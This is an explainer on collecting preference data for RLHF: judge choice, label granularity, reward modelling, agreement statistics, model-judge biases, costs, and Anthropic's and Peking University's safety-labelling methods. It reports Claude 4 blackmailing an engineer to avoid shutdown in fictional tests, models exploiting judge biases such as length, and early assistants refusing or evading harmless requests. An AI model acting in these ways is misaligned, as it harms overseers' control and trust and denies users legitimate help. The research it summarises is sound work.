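# Choosing judges and granularity for preference data

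## Preference data, judges and granularity

Preference data records judgments about which of an AI system's answers to a prompt is better. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers people prefer, usually through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also use it to rank finished models against each other. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*).

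Anyone collecting preference data has to choose the judges and the granularity of their judgments. A judge is the person or model that evaluates an answer, and a model judge is a language model used in place of a person. Granularity is how finely each judgment is made. Judges can evaluate an answer as a whole, by quality, by step or by single criterion, on a scale of two or more values.

### Five labels for the same two answers

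Suppose a user wants to mix five litres of cleaning solution using one part bleach to nine parts water, as the bottle directs. The user asks how much bleach to pour in and whether adding vinegar would help. Answer A divides five litres by the ten total parts and gets half a litre of bleach, but it doesn't address the vinegar. Answer B divides five litres by nine and gets 0.56 litres, which is slightly too much, but it warns the user never to mix bleach with vinegar because the mixture gives off chlorine gas.

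A judge could record any of the following.

| Kind of label | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | worse | better |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Score per quality, 1 to 5 | accuracy 5, safety 1 | accuracy 3, safety 5 |
| Step labels | "ten parts": right; "5 ÷ 10 = 0.5": right | "divide by nine": wrong; "5 ÷ 9 = 0.56": right or wrong, depending on the convention |
| Rubric criteria | half a litre (3 points): met; vinegar warning (5 points): not met; total 3 of 8 | half a litre: not met; vinegar warning: met; total 5 of 8 |

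The pairwise comparison is the quickest judgment to make but reveals the least about the judge's reasons. Another judge who cares more about the arithmetic could reasonably prefer A, and the two verdicts would seem to contradict each other. Separate scores for each quality would show that both judges saw the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. Step labels show where the mistake is, unlike an outcome label, which covers only the final answer. They also require a convention for labeling steps like B's second one, where the division is correct but starts from a wrong premise.

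In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback along nine dimensions, several of which separate the rows of the table. Feedback can be absolute (about one answer) or relative (comparing two or more). It can address a whole instance of behaviour or one feature of it. For generated text, it can apply to a single token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence, a reasoning step or an entire task. They note that pairwise preferences are now so common that many people treat RLHF as a synonym for learning from preferences.

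Relative labels scale worse than absolute ratings. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so covering ten models takes 45 comparisons per prompt but only ten ratings. However, ratings can miss a small difference between two good answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes.

Finer scales can also carry more information. A two-way choice carries at most one bit, while a pair of five-point ratings carries up to 4.6 bits. The gain is real only if the judge can tell a 3 from a 4 and would give the same ratings again on another day.

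### From labels to a reward model

A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so developers commonly fit a reward model, a model that learns from preference data to score new answers. For pairwise comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a judge prefers one of them:

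P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of B − score of A

If the reward model scores answer A at 0.5 and answer B at 1.5, the gap d is 1 and the formula gives B a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty over all pairs. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's recorded choice. With a gap of 1 in B's favour, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose B and 1.31 if the judge chose A. If 73 of 100 judges chose B, the penalty on this pair is lowest at a gap of about 1. If all 100 chose B, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, so this pair alone does not limit the gap.

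A reward model can learn to predict ratings directly, or a developer can convert them into pairs in which the higher-rated answer wins. If answers are scored separately on each quality, the model predicts a score for each one, and the developer decides how to combine them. A model trained on step labels learns to predict the probability that each step is correct. Rubric points can serve as the reward without another model if a judge is available to award them for each new answer.

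In every case, training then pushes the language model towards whatever scores highly. If the judges in the bleach example had consistently overlooked the missing warning, the reward model would have learned not to penalise the omission.

### Standard, judge and unit

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for checking an answer. A person or a model has to apply it, so it is not a third option beside human and model judges. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that contractors at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data, grade an AI system's financial memos and legal briefs by hand against detailed rubrics. Even a criterion as plain as "warns against vinegar" requires some judgment, because the grader must decide whether "vinegar is not really necessary" counts as a warning.

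Choosing judges and granularity for preference data means deciding who sets the standard, who applies it, and what unit they judge. These can vary separately. A physician can write criteria for a model to apply. A company can write a safety policy and hire people to apply it to whole answers or single sentences. A Chatbot Arena visitor both sets and applies the standard, since the only instruction is to pick the reply they prefer. Some judges also get a reference answer, a correct or exemplary solution to consult while judging. This changes what the judge knows, but doesn't determine who sets the standard or what unit is judged.

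### Agreement and chance

Researchers usually check a judge by measuring its agreement with another judge, which is the share of items on which their verdicts match. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest model judge in their 2023 tests, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to persuade researchers to accept model judges.

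Raw agreement can flatter, though, because two judges who answer carelessly will still match sometimes. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Suppose two judges check the same 100 answers for safety, and each marks 90 as safe and 10 as unsafe. They would agree on 82% of the answers by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they agree on 86%, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22, which is little better than chance. If the same 86% came from pairwise comparisons in which each judge chose the first answer half the time, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

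High agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are accurate. Two judges who each pick the right answer 70% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, agree on only 58% of two-way choices. Judges who tend to make the same mistakes agree more often without being more accurate. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward may not exist where the only test of an output is subjective taste. Disagreement over a poem, for example, may reflect differences in readers' tastes, and averaging the judgments discards that information.

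### Random error and bias

When a right answer exists, the kind of error matters as much as its size. Collecting more labels reduces random error, which varies independently from label to label, but does not remove bias, which pushes the labels in the same direction.

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and errs independently. A majority of three judges is then right 78.4% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%). A majority of five is right 83.7% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

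Now suppose the judges share a weakness for long answers. In one fifth of the pairs, the worse answer is much longer, and every judge picks it. On the remaining pairs, each judge is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Number of judges | Correct majority, independent errors | Correct majority, one shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
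| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Very many | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

The two situations look the same with one judge and are hard to tell apart with three. The second panel can never pass 80%, however much anyone spends on it. Its members would also agree with each other more than the first panel's, so selecting for high agreement would favour the worse data. Real judges fall somewhere between the columns. People share biases, and model judges tend to err on the same items, so a second model often adds less than the independent case suggests.

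### Known biases of model judges

Model judges have three recurring biases. They favor answers because of their position in the order, favor longer answers, and favor their own output. Zheng and colleagues' 2023 paper described all three, and newer models still show them.

Order bias is the easiest to test, because a researcher can swap the two answers and ask again. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did so with four model judges and 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to name a winner, they reversed their verdict by choosing the same position both times in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest share, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. A judge choosing at random would do so in 50% of pairs. Asking narrower questions does not remove the bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, the judges favoured the first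 answer on every criterion and in every language. Their verdicts stayed the same after the swap in 70% of comparisons on overall quality, but in 62% to 66% on single criteria such as relevance or truthfulness, possibly because two answers are more often nearly tied on a single criterion.

Zheng and colleagues suggest two remedies for position bias. One is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the computing and produces more ties. The other is to randomise the order, which leaves each label as unreliable as before but turns the bias into random error that averages out over a large set.

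Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are often better, and people like them too. *PRIMEAPE* therefore compared model judges with human annotators. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did. When annotators saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, compared with about half if length had no effect.

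The evidence is least settled on whether judges favor their own output, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more, but they considered the data too limited to support a conclusion. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that self-preference is hard to establish because a judge may prefer its own text simply because that text is better.

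Such biases distort rankings in evaluation, but they can do more damage in training. A model trained with a biased judge can learn to exploit the bias instead of improving its answers, because padding an answer is easier than correcting it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) stresses this risk.

### What a label costs

The price of a human label is mostly the time it takes multiplied by hourly pay. In October 2026 recruiters for specialists were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Mercor put its average pay at $105 an hour in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, which also found generalists earning $50 an hour.

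Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that rate, a client pays roughly $1.50 for every dollar a contractor earns. If an expert on $105 an hour takes ten minutes over a comparison, the expert earns $17.50 and the label costs the client about $26. A majority vote of five such experts costs about $131 per pair.

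Writing a rubric adds a fixed upfront cost. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Three hours of writing at the average rate would cost the client about $470 before review. That is expensive for grading one answer, but spread over 500 answers to the same question, it falls below a dollar each, and applying the rubric becomes the main expense.

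When a model does the judging, the computing usually costs far less than a person's time, but more careful prompts can raise the cost. Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, which raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped from 65% to 77.5%. The longer prompt made each call four times as expensive, and they cautioned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate.

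## Human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harmlessness at Anthropic

In 2022, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed how it judged harmlessness when training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. In April it published a method in which crowdworkers compared answers for both qualities. By December a language model was comparing answers for harmlessness using a short list of written principles, and people judged only helpfulness.

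### Two tasks for crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended text conversations with a language model. At each turn the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation produced about four pairwise comparisons.

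In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. Training then treated the less harmful reply as the better one.

The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but the longer instructions for the helpfulness task warned them to distrust web links, because the model had no internet access and often made links up. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, so each label recorded only which reply the worker preferred.

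They collected the data in three batches, using better models each time.

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | an early model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | the replies an early reward model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

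Anthropic released data from the project as HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless"), and other researchers have used it widely, including to test the RLTHF method. Each pair has a label for either helpfulness or harmlessness, whereas the later Safe RLHF project labeled each pair for both.

About 20 prolific workers supplied roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers kept workers who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, guessing that good writers would also be good judges, and did not screen anyone for agreement. When the researchers later checked about 320 pairs of replies, they agreed with the workers on only about 63%, which they called poor. This is a kappa of 0.26 if each reply was equally likely to win. The usual remedy is to score workers against each other or against an agreed answer key, but it suited these conversations badly because workers who raised difficult topics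 had to compare replies that were harder to tell apart, which lowered their agreement scores.

Even so, the largest reward model trained on these labels agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. That would make sense if much of the disagreement was random error. Other mistakes look more like a shared bias. Workers often preferred replies with dead web links, although their instructions said that lying isn't helpful.

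### How the labels came to reward refusals

To measure the conflict between the two goals, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on different mixtures of the data, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data tended to pick the wrong reply in harmlessness comparisons, doing far worse than chance, and the reverse was also true. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this, especially for larger models. Giving harmlessness errors ten times the weight lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but by only 1.5% in the largest, which had 52 billion.

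A reward model that handles both helpfulness and harmlessness can still produce an assistant that favours one too heavily. Some early versions recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. On red-teaming prompts, a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score, and recognising a harmful request is easier to learn than giving good help.

The researchers traced part of the problem to their own instructions, which had workers always continue from the more harmful reply. As a result, the data after the first turn contained few examples of handling a harmful request well, and the model learned what to avoid but not what to do instead. They had hoped the model would act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it.

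Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The researchers also advised others to have workers choose the better reply, although in early trials some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the least harmful response.

### A model takes over the harmlessness labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a model. They called their list of written principles a constitution.

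Before any labelling, they had a helpful assistant answer red-teaming prompts, criticise its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrite them, four times over. They then trained a model on the rewritten answers. This gave them an assistant that was already less harmful, and they used it to produce the pairs for labelling:

1. The assistant writes two replies to a prompt meant to provoke harm.
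2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the reply "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. A separate model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two replies as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. A few worked examples come first.
4. The program reads off the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option and rescales the two to add up to 100%.
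5. The pair and its two probabilities go into the training data for the reward model.

If the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.30 and option B 0.10, rescaling produces a soft label of 75% for A and 25% for B. A hard label would record only that A won. Like a split vote among human judges, a soft label limits how far apart training pushes the two scores, in this case to about 1.1 points. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly accurate.

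The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This made it a better judge on test questions, but the reasoning usually committed it to one option, so its probabilities were near 0% or 100%. Training on these probabilities made the assistant's replies more extreme, so the researchers limited every label to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, the best score gap is 0.4 for even the most confident verdict.

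The final training set combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the feedback model with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. One reward model learned from both, and the rest of the training did not change.

Drawing the principles at random made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout. Quirks in one principle's wording affect only some of the labels, so quirks from different principles can partly cancel out, but the feedback model's own biases affect all the labels.

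### What changed in the assistant

Crowdworkers then compared 24 versions of the assistants in new conversations, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The assistants trained on model labels were significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the model write out its reasoning when labelling made the assistants slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

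The assistants trained on model labels were also almost never evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the assistant trained on human labels said it couldn't respond, while the one trained on model labels said that women should choose work that suits their interests and talents, and gave some examples.

Too much training brought back a version of the old problem. Some replies became harsh, and others included stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers, which seemed to help. With human labels, a similar change would have required giving workers new instructions and collecting new comparisons.

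The results do not show that the model was a better judge than people, because the standard changed along with the judge. The human labels came from workers who picked the more harmful reply. For the new tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The tests therefore penalised the older assistants for evasiveness that their labels had encouraged. Human training labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap, but Anthropic did not collect any. The new assistants also had about four times as many harmlessness comparisons as the April project had collected, and started from the rewritten answers.

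### Why harmlessness and not helpfulness

One reason to have a model label harmlessness was that red-teaming is unpleasant work, in which people spend hours trying to produce offensive or dangerous text and then read it. In the April project, Anthropic warned workers that they might see upsetting content and frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task. The December paper calls such work "rather unsavory" and suggests that developers may no longer need large numbers of people to do it. The new method still relied on some human work. People had written 42,496 of the red-teaming prompts, while a model wrote the other 140,335, and crowdworkers tested the finished assistants.

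Harmlessness was also easier to put into words than helpfulness. In April, Bai and colleagues had argued that human feedback is most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Helpfulness fits that description well, since a good poem has little in common with a good answer about tax. For harmlessness, 16 principles were enough, each a few sentences at most, and several have nearly the same meaning. OpenAI later wrote much more detailed safety rules for its Rule-Based Rewards.

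Finally, written principles let Anthropic discourage evasive answers directly. The crowdworkers' preference for refusals was spread across tens of thousands of choices, so nobody could simply edit it out.

The split was partly an experimental choice. The researchers wanted to show that the method could work without any human harmlessness labels, and they expected that a model could eventually judge helpfulness too. They did not test whether helpfulness still needed human judges.

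### Prices and win rates

The following year, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had the company's PaLM 2 Large model relabel the pairs in existing sets of human comparisons, including HH-RLHF, then trained one assistant on the human labels and another on the model labels. Training on model labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

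Human raters compared the results with a baseline assistant that had not had this training. For harmlessness, they instead rated each reply as harmless or harmful. The last two columns show how often each reward model agreed with human labels it had not seen in training.

| Task | Result, human labels | Result, model labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, model labels |
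|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (wins against baseline) | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue (wins against baseline) | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue (replies rated harmless; baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, but the difference in harmlessness was, and it remained after a correction for the length of the replies. Switching to model labels lowered the reward models' accuracy by 8.2 points on helpfulness and only 2.4 on harmlessness, which supports Anthropic's choice to use model labels for harmlessness. The 88% does not measure overall quality, because an assistant that refused every request would probably score close to 100%.

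Lee and colleagues estimate that a model label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The model estimate covers two calls per pair, one for each order of the replies, to reduce order bias. Each call used about 830 input tokens and 61 output tokens, priced at GPT-4's 2023 rates. The human estimate is based on 304 words of reading at about $0.11 per 50 words, the rate Google Cloud's annotation service charged. At these prices, Anthropic's 182,831 harmlessness labels would have cost about $11,000 from a model or $122,000 from people.

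The estimate is only a rough guide because it uses GPT-4's prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. It also assumes ordinary annotators, not highly paid specialists. For fields such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues still recommended carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

Combining human and model labels did not help in their one test, which was on summaries. An assistant trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

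### Do model comparisons add anything?

A developer who has a strong model to judge answers could also use it to write them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether that would work just as well.

Many open-source projects at the time first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then improved it using comparisons from the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the win rate on a standard test by more than 10 points. But when Sharma and colleagues skipped the comparisons and trained the model to imitate GPT-4's answers, it did as well or better with every base model they tried. When they used GPT-4 for both steps, the comparisons added little or nothing, so most of the apparent benefit had come from replacing GPT-3.5 with a stronger teacher.

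The test should have favoured the comparisons, since the same model, with the same instructions, provided the training labels and graded the final answers. One possible explanation is that a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. If a weak model's answers are all mediocre, picking the best of them may improve the model less than training it on a good answer from a stronger model.

The objection is weaker for human labels, because people usually find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one. Comparing answers may take a model more compute than writing one, since it has to read both.

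It is also less clear how far the objection applies to harmlessness, which Sharma and colleagues did not study. Anthropic's assistant had already learned from rewritten answers before the comparisons began, and the comparisons still made it significantly more harmless. Lee and colleagues didn't compare their assistants with one trained to imitate PaLM 2 Large's own answers, so their results don't settle the question for summaries and helpfulness.

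### Anthropic's training since 2025

Feedback on chat answers was still central to Anthropic's safety training in 2025. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues report in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that most of the data used to make the Claude 4 models helpful, honest and harmless was standard RLHF data from chats. They do not say how much of it was labelled by people and how much by models.

That data did not prepare the models for every situation. In fictional tests where Claude 4 could act on its own, for instance by reading and sending emails, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which included no examples of the model using tools such as email.

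Anthropic first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. A model judge checked that the AI had behaved well in each one. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well, probably because that model had not learned to recognise good behaviour in such situations. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%.

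Training Claude on conversations in which it advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as the best of the earlier examples, with about 1/28 as much text. It also carried over better to other tests.

To create these conversations, the researchers had Claude draft an answer and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. The rewriting mattered most, as misbehaviour was 19% without it and about 1% with the full method. Claude used the principles to improve an answer, as in the first stage of the 2022 method, rather than to choose between two answers.

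The constitution has changed a great deal since 2022. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is about 20,000 words long and describes Claude's intended character and values. Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes a move away from explicit principles towards judgment in each situation.

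Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that such methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, which still depends on rewarding the right behaviour.

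## Separate human labels for helpfulness and safety in Safe RLHF

A group at Peking University had people judge every pair of answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers judged each pair for only one quality. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reason with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Answer B is fuller and better organised. B is more helpful and A is less harmful, so a judge who can give only one verdict has to decide which matters more.

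Most people would choose A, but other pairs are harder to judge. In one pair from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the group's later dataset, both answers explain how to break into a government database. Annotators marked one answer as more helpful and the other as less harmful. As in the bleach example, judges giving a single label could weigh helpfulness and harmlessness differently, and the label would not show how they had weighed them.

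In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "alignment discretion". They found that annotators in both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF often used it arbitrarily. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often disagree about refusals.

### Two rankings and a safety label

The Peking University annotators worked in two stages. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because the annotators judged each answer together with its question, a refusal to help with a dangerous request counted as safe.

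The annotators then ranked several answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues collected 3 to 6 answers per prompt, which gives 3 to 15 pairs. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, used the same scheme to build a public dataset with 361,903 pairs for each quality. For harmlessness, they required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one.

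In early consultations, the Safe RLHF researchers learned that crowdworkers could struggle to judge helpfulness and safety independently. The researchers therefore wrote a guide with examples.

### A reward, a cost and a limit

The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons train a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers.

Comparisons alone cannot tell the cost model where harm begins, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. The safety labels fix this by adding a second penalty for each answer:

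penalty = log(1 + exp(−s × cost)), where s = 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one

An unsafe answer with a cost of 2 adds a penalty of 0.13, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. In the first round, the cost model gave 95.62% of test answers a cost with the correct sign, but identified the more harmful answer in only 74.47% of pairs.

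The language model then learns to solve a constrained problem:

maximise the average reward, while keeping the average cost at or below a limit

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the cost of every answer, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average. To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward. In simplified form, training raises this score:

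score = (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The multiplier changes as training proceeds:

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

α controls how fast λ changes. In the second and third rounds, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. Suppose λ is 1 and the average cost is −1, which exceeds the limit by 2. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.08, so λ becomes 1.08. If the average cost stayed at −1, λ would reach 1.6 after five updates and 4.0 after ten, when cost would count four times as much as reward. Once the average cost drops below −3, λ shrinks and training can give more weight to helpfulness.

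A simpler method is to fix the weight in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.01 and 100. The highest and lowest weights improved one quality but worsened the other. The moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Three rounds of training

The researchers started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model that often complied with harmful requests. In each round, they collected and labelled new answers, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers.

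Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. When humans compared the two models directly, Beaver-v3 gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 was the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

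Some test prompts came from the same red-teaming that supplied training prompts, so the 2.45% may not hold for new kinds of attack. The figure also depends on what counts as harm. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed several. The researchers classed this as a successful attack, though a teacher preparing a classroom debate might prefer it to Beaver-v3's refusal.

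### Severity levels and help from GPT-4

PKU-SafeRLHF contains safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs and 166,800 preference comparisons. It expanded the harm categories from 14 to 19 and added three levels of severity:

| Level | Response needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | simple personal measures | verbally attacking someone |
| Moderate | government or professional help | organised street-level drug dealing |
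| Severe | national or international resources | a terrorist attack causing mass casualties |

The severity scale was harder to learn than the safe-or-unsafe label. A content filter trained on the labels was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe answers and 85% accurate on severity. It recognised 85% of moderate cases, but only 47% of minor and 64% of severe ones. The cost model learned from comparisons and safe-or-unsafe labels, not from the severity levels.

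The group also used GPT-4, because people's labels had varied widely even after extensive training and human quality checks had become a bottleneck. GPT-4 suggested labels with explanations, and annotators made the final decision. GPT-4 then checked 20% of each batch, and the group returned the batch for relabelling if fewer than 80% of those labels passed. Human inspectors and researchers checked smaller samples afterwards.

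GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 86.2% of items, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did (83.8%). However, the crowdworkers' labels were not independent of GPT-4's, and GPT-4's own inspection could also miss a bias in its suggestions.

The separate safety label matters because the safer answer in a pair can still be unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that the answer marked as safer was unsafe in 82.2% of them. A model trained only to imitate the answers marked as safer would learn from many harmful ones.

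### Do separate labels work better?

To test separate labels, Dai and colleagues also had annotators give a single overall preference for answers from the first round. Annotators agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness labels and 66.53% of safety labels, but only 61.65% of overall preferences. Assuming each answer was equally likely to win, the kappas are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Researchers checking a sample approved at least 90% of the separate labels but fewer than 80% of the overall preferences.

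Separate labels may not reliably increase agreement between annotators. In BeaverTails, agreement on separate labels was 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, about the same as for the combined labels in Safe RLHF. Agreement on harmlessness may also partly reflect the safety label on each answer, which annotators could see while ranking. Agreement was higher, at 81.68%, when annotators judged only whether an answer was safe or unsafe.

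The table compares assistants trained on the two datasets by how often each one beat the version it started from. Alpaca 1, 2 and 3 are built on successive generations of Meta's Llama models.

| Dataset and model | Helpfulness, combined label | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, combined label | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B | 65.1% | 85.6% | 68.6% | 82.6% |
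| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Models trained with separate labels did better in every comparison, by 14 to 21 points in BeaverTails but only 0.4 to 6 points in PKU-SafeRLHF. One possible reason for the smaller advantage is that the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators gave their combined verdicts alongside the separate ones, which may have made them more careful. Some of the improvement may also come from the training method, because only the models with separate labels used the adjustable multiplier.

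In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examine whether one reward model can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both, all from HH-RLHF. Of the test items that at least one of the two single-goal models got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests.

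That standard is demanding because it combines the successes of two models. On the 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 51% for the models trained only on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had also found that the conflict faded in larger models. The study is stronger evidence for training separate reward models than for asking annotators separate questions, because each HH-RLHF pair has only one label.

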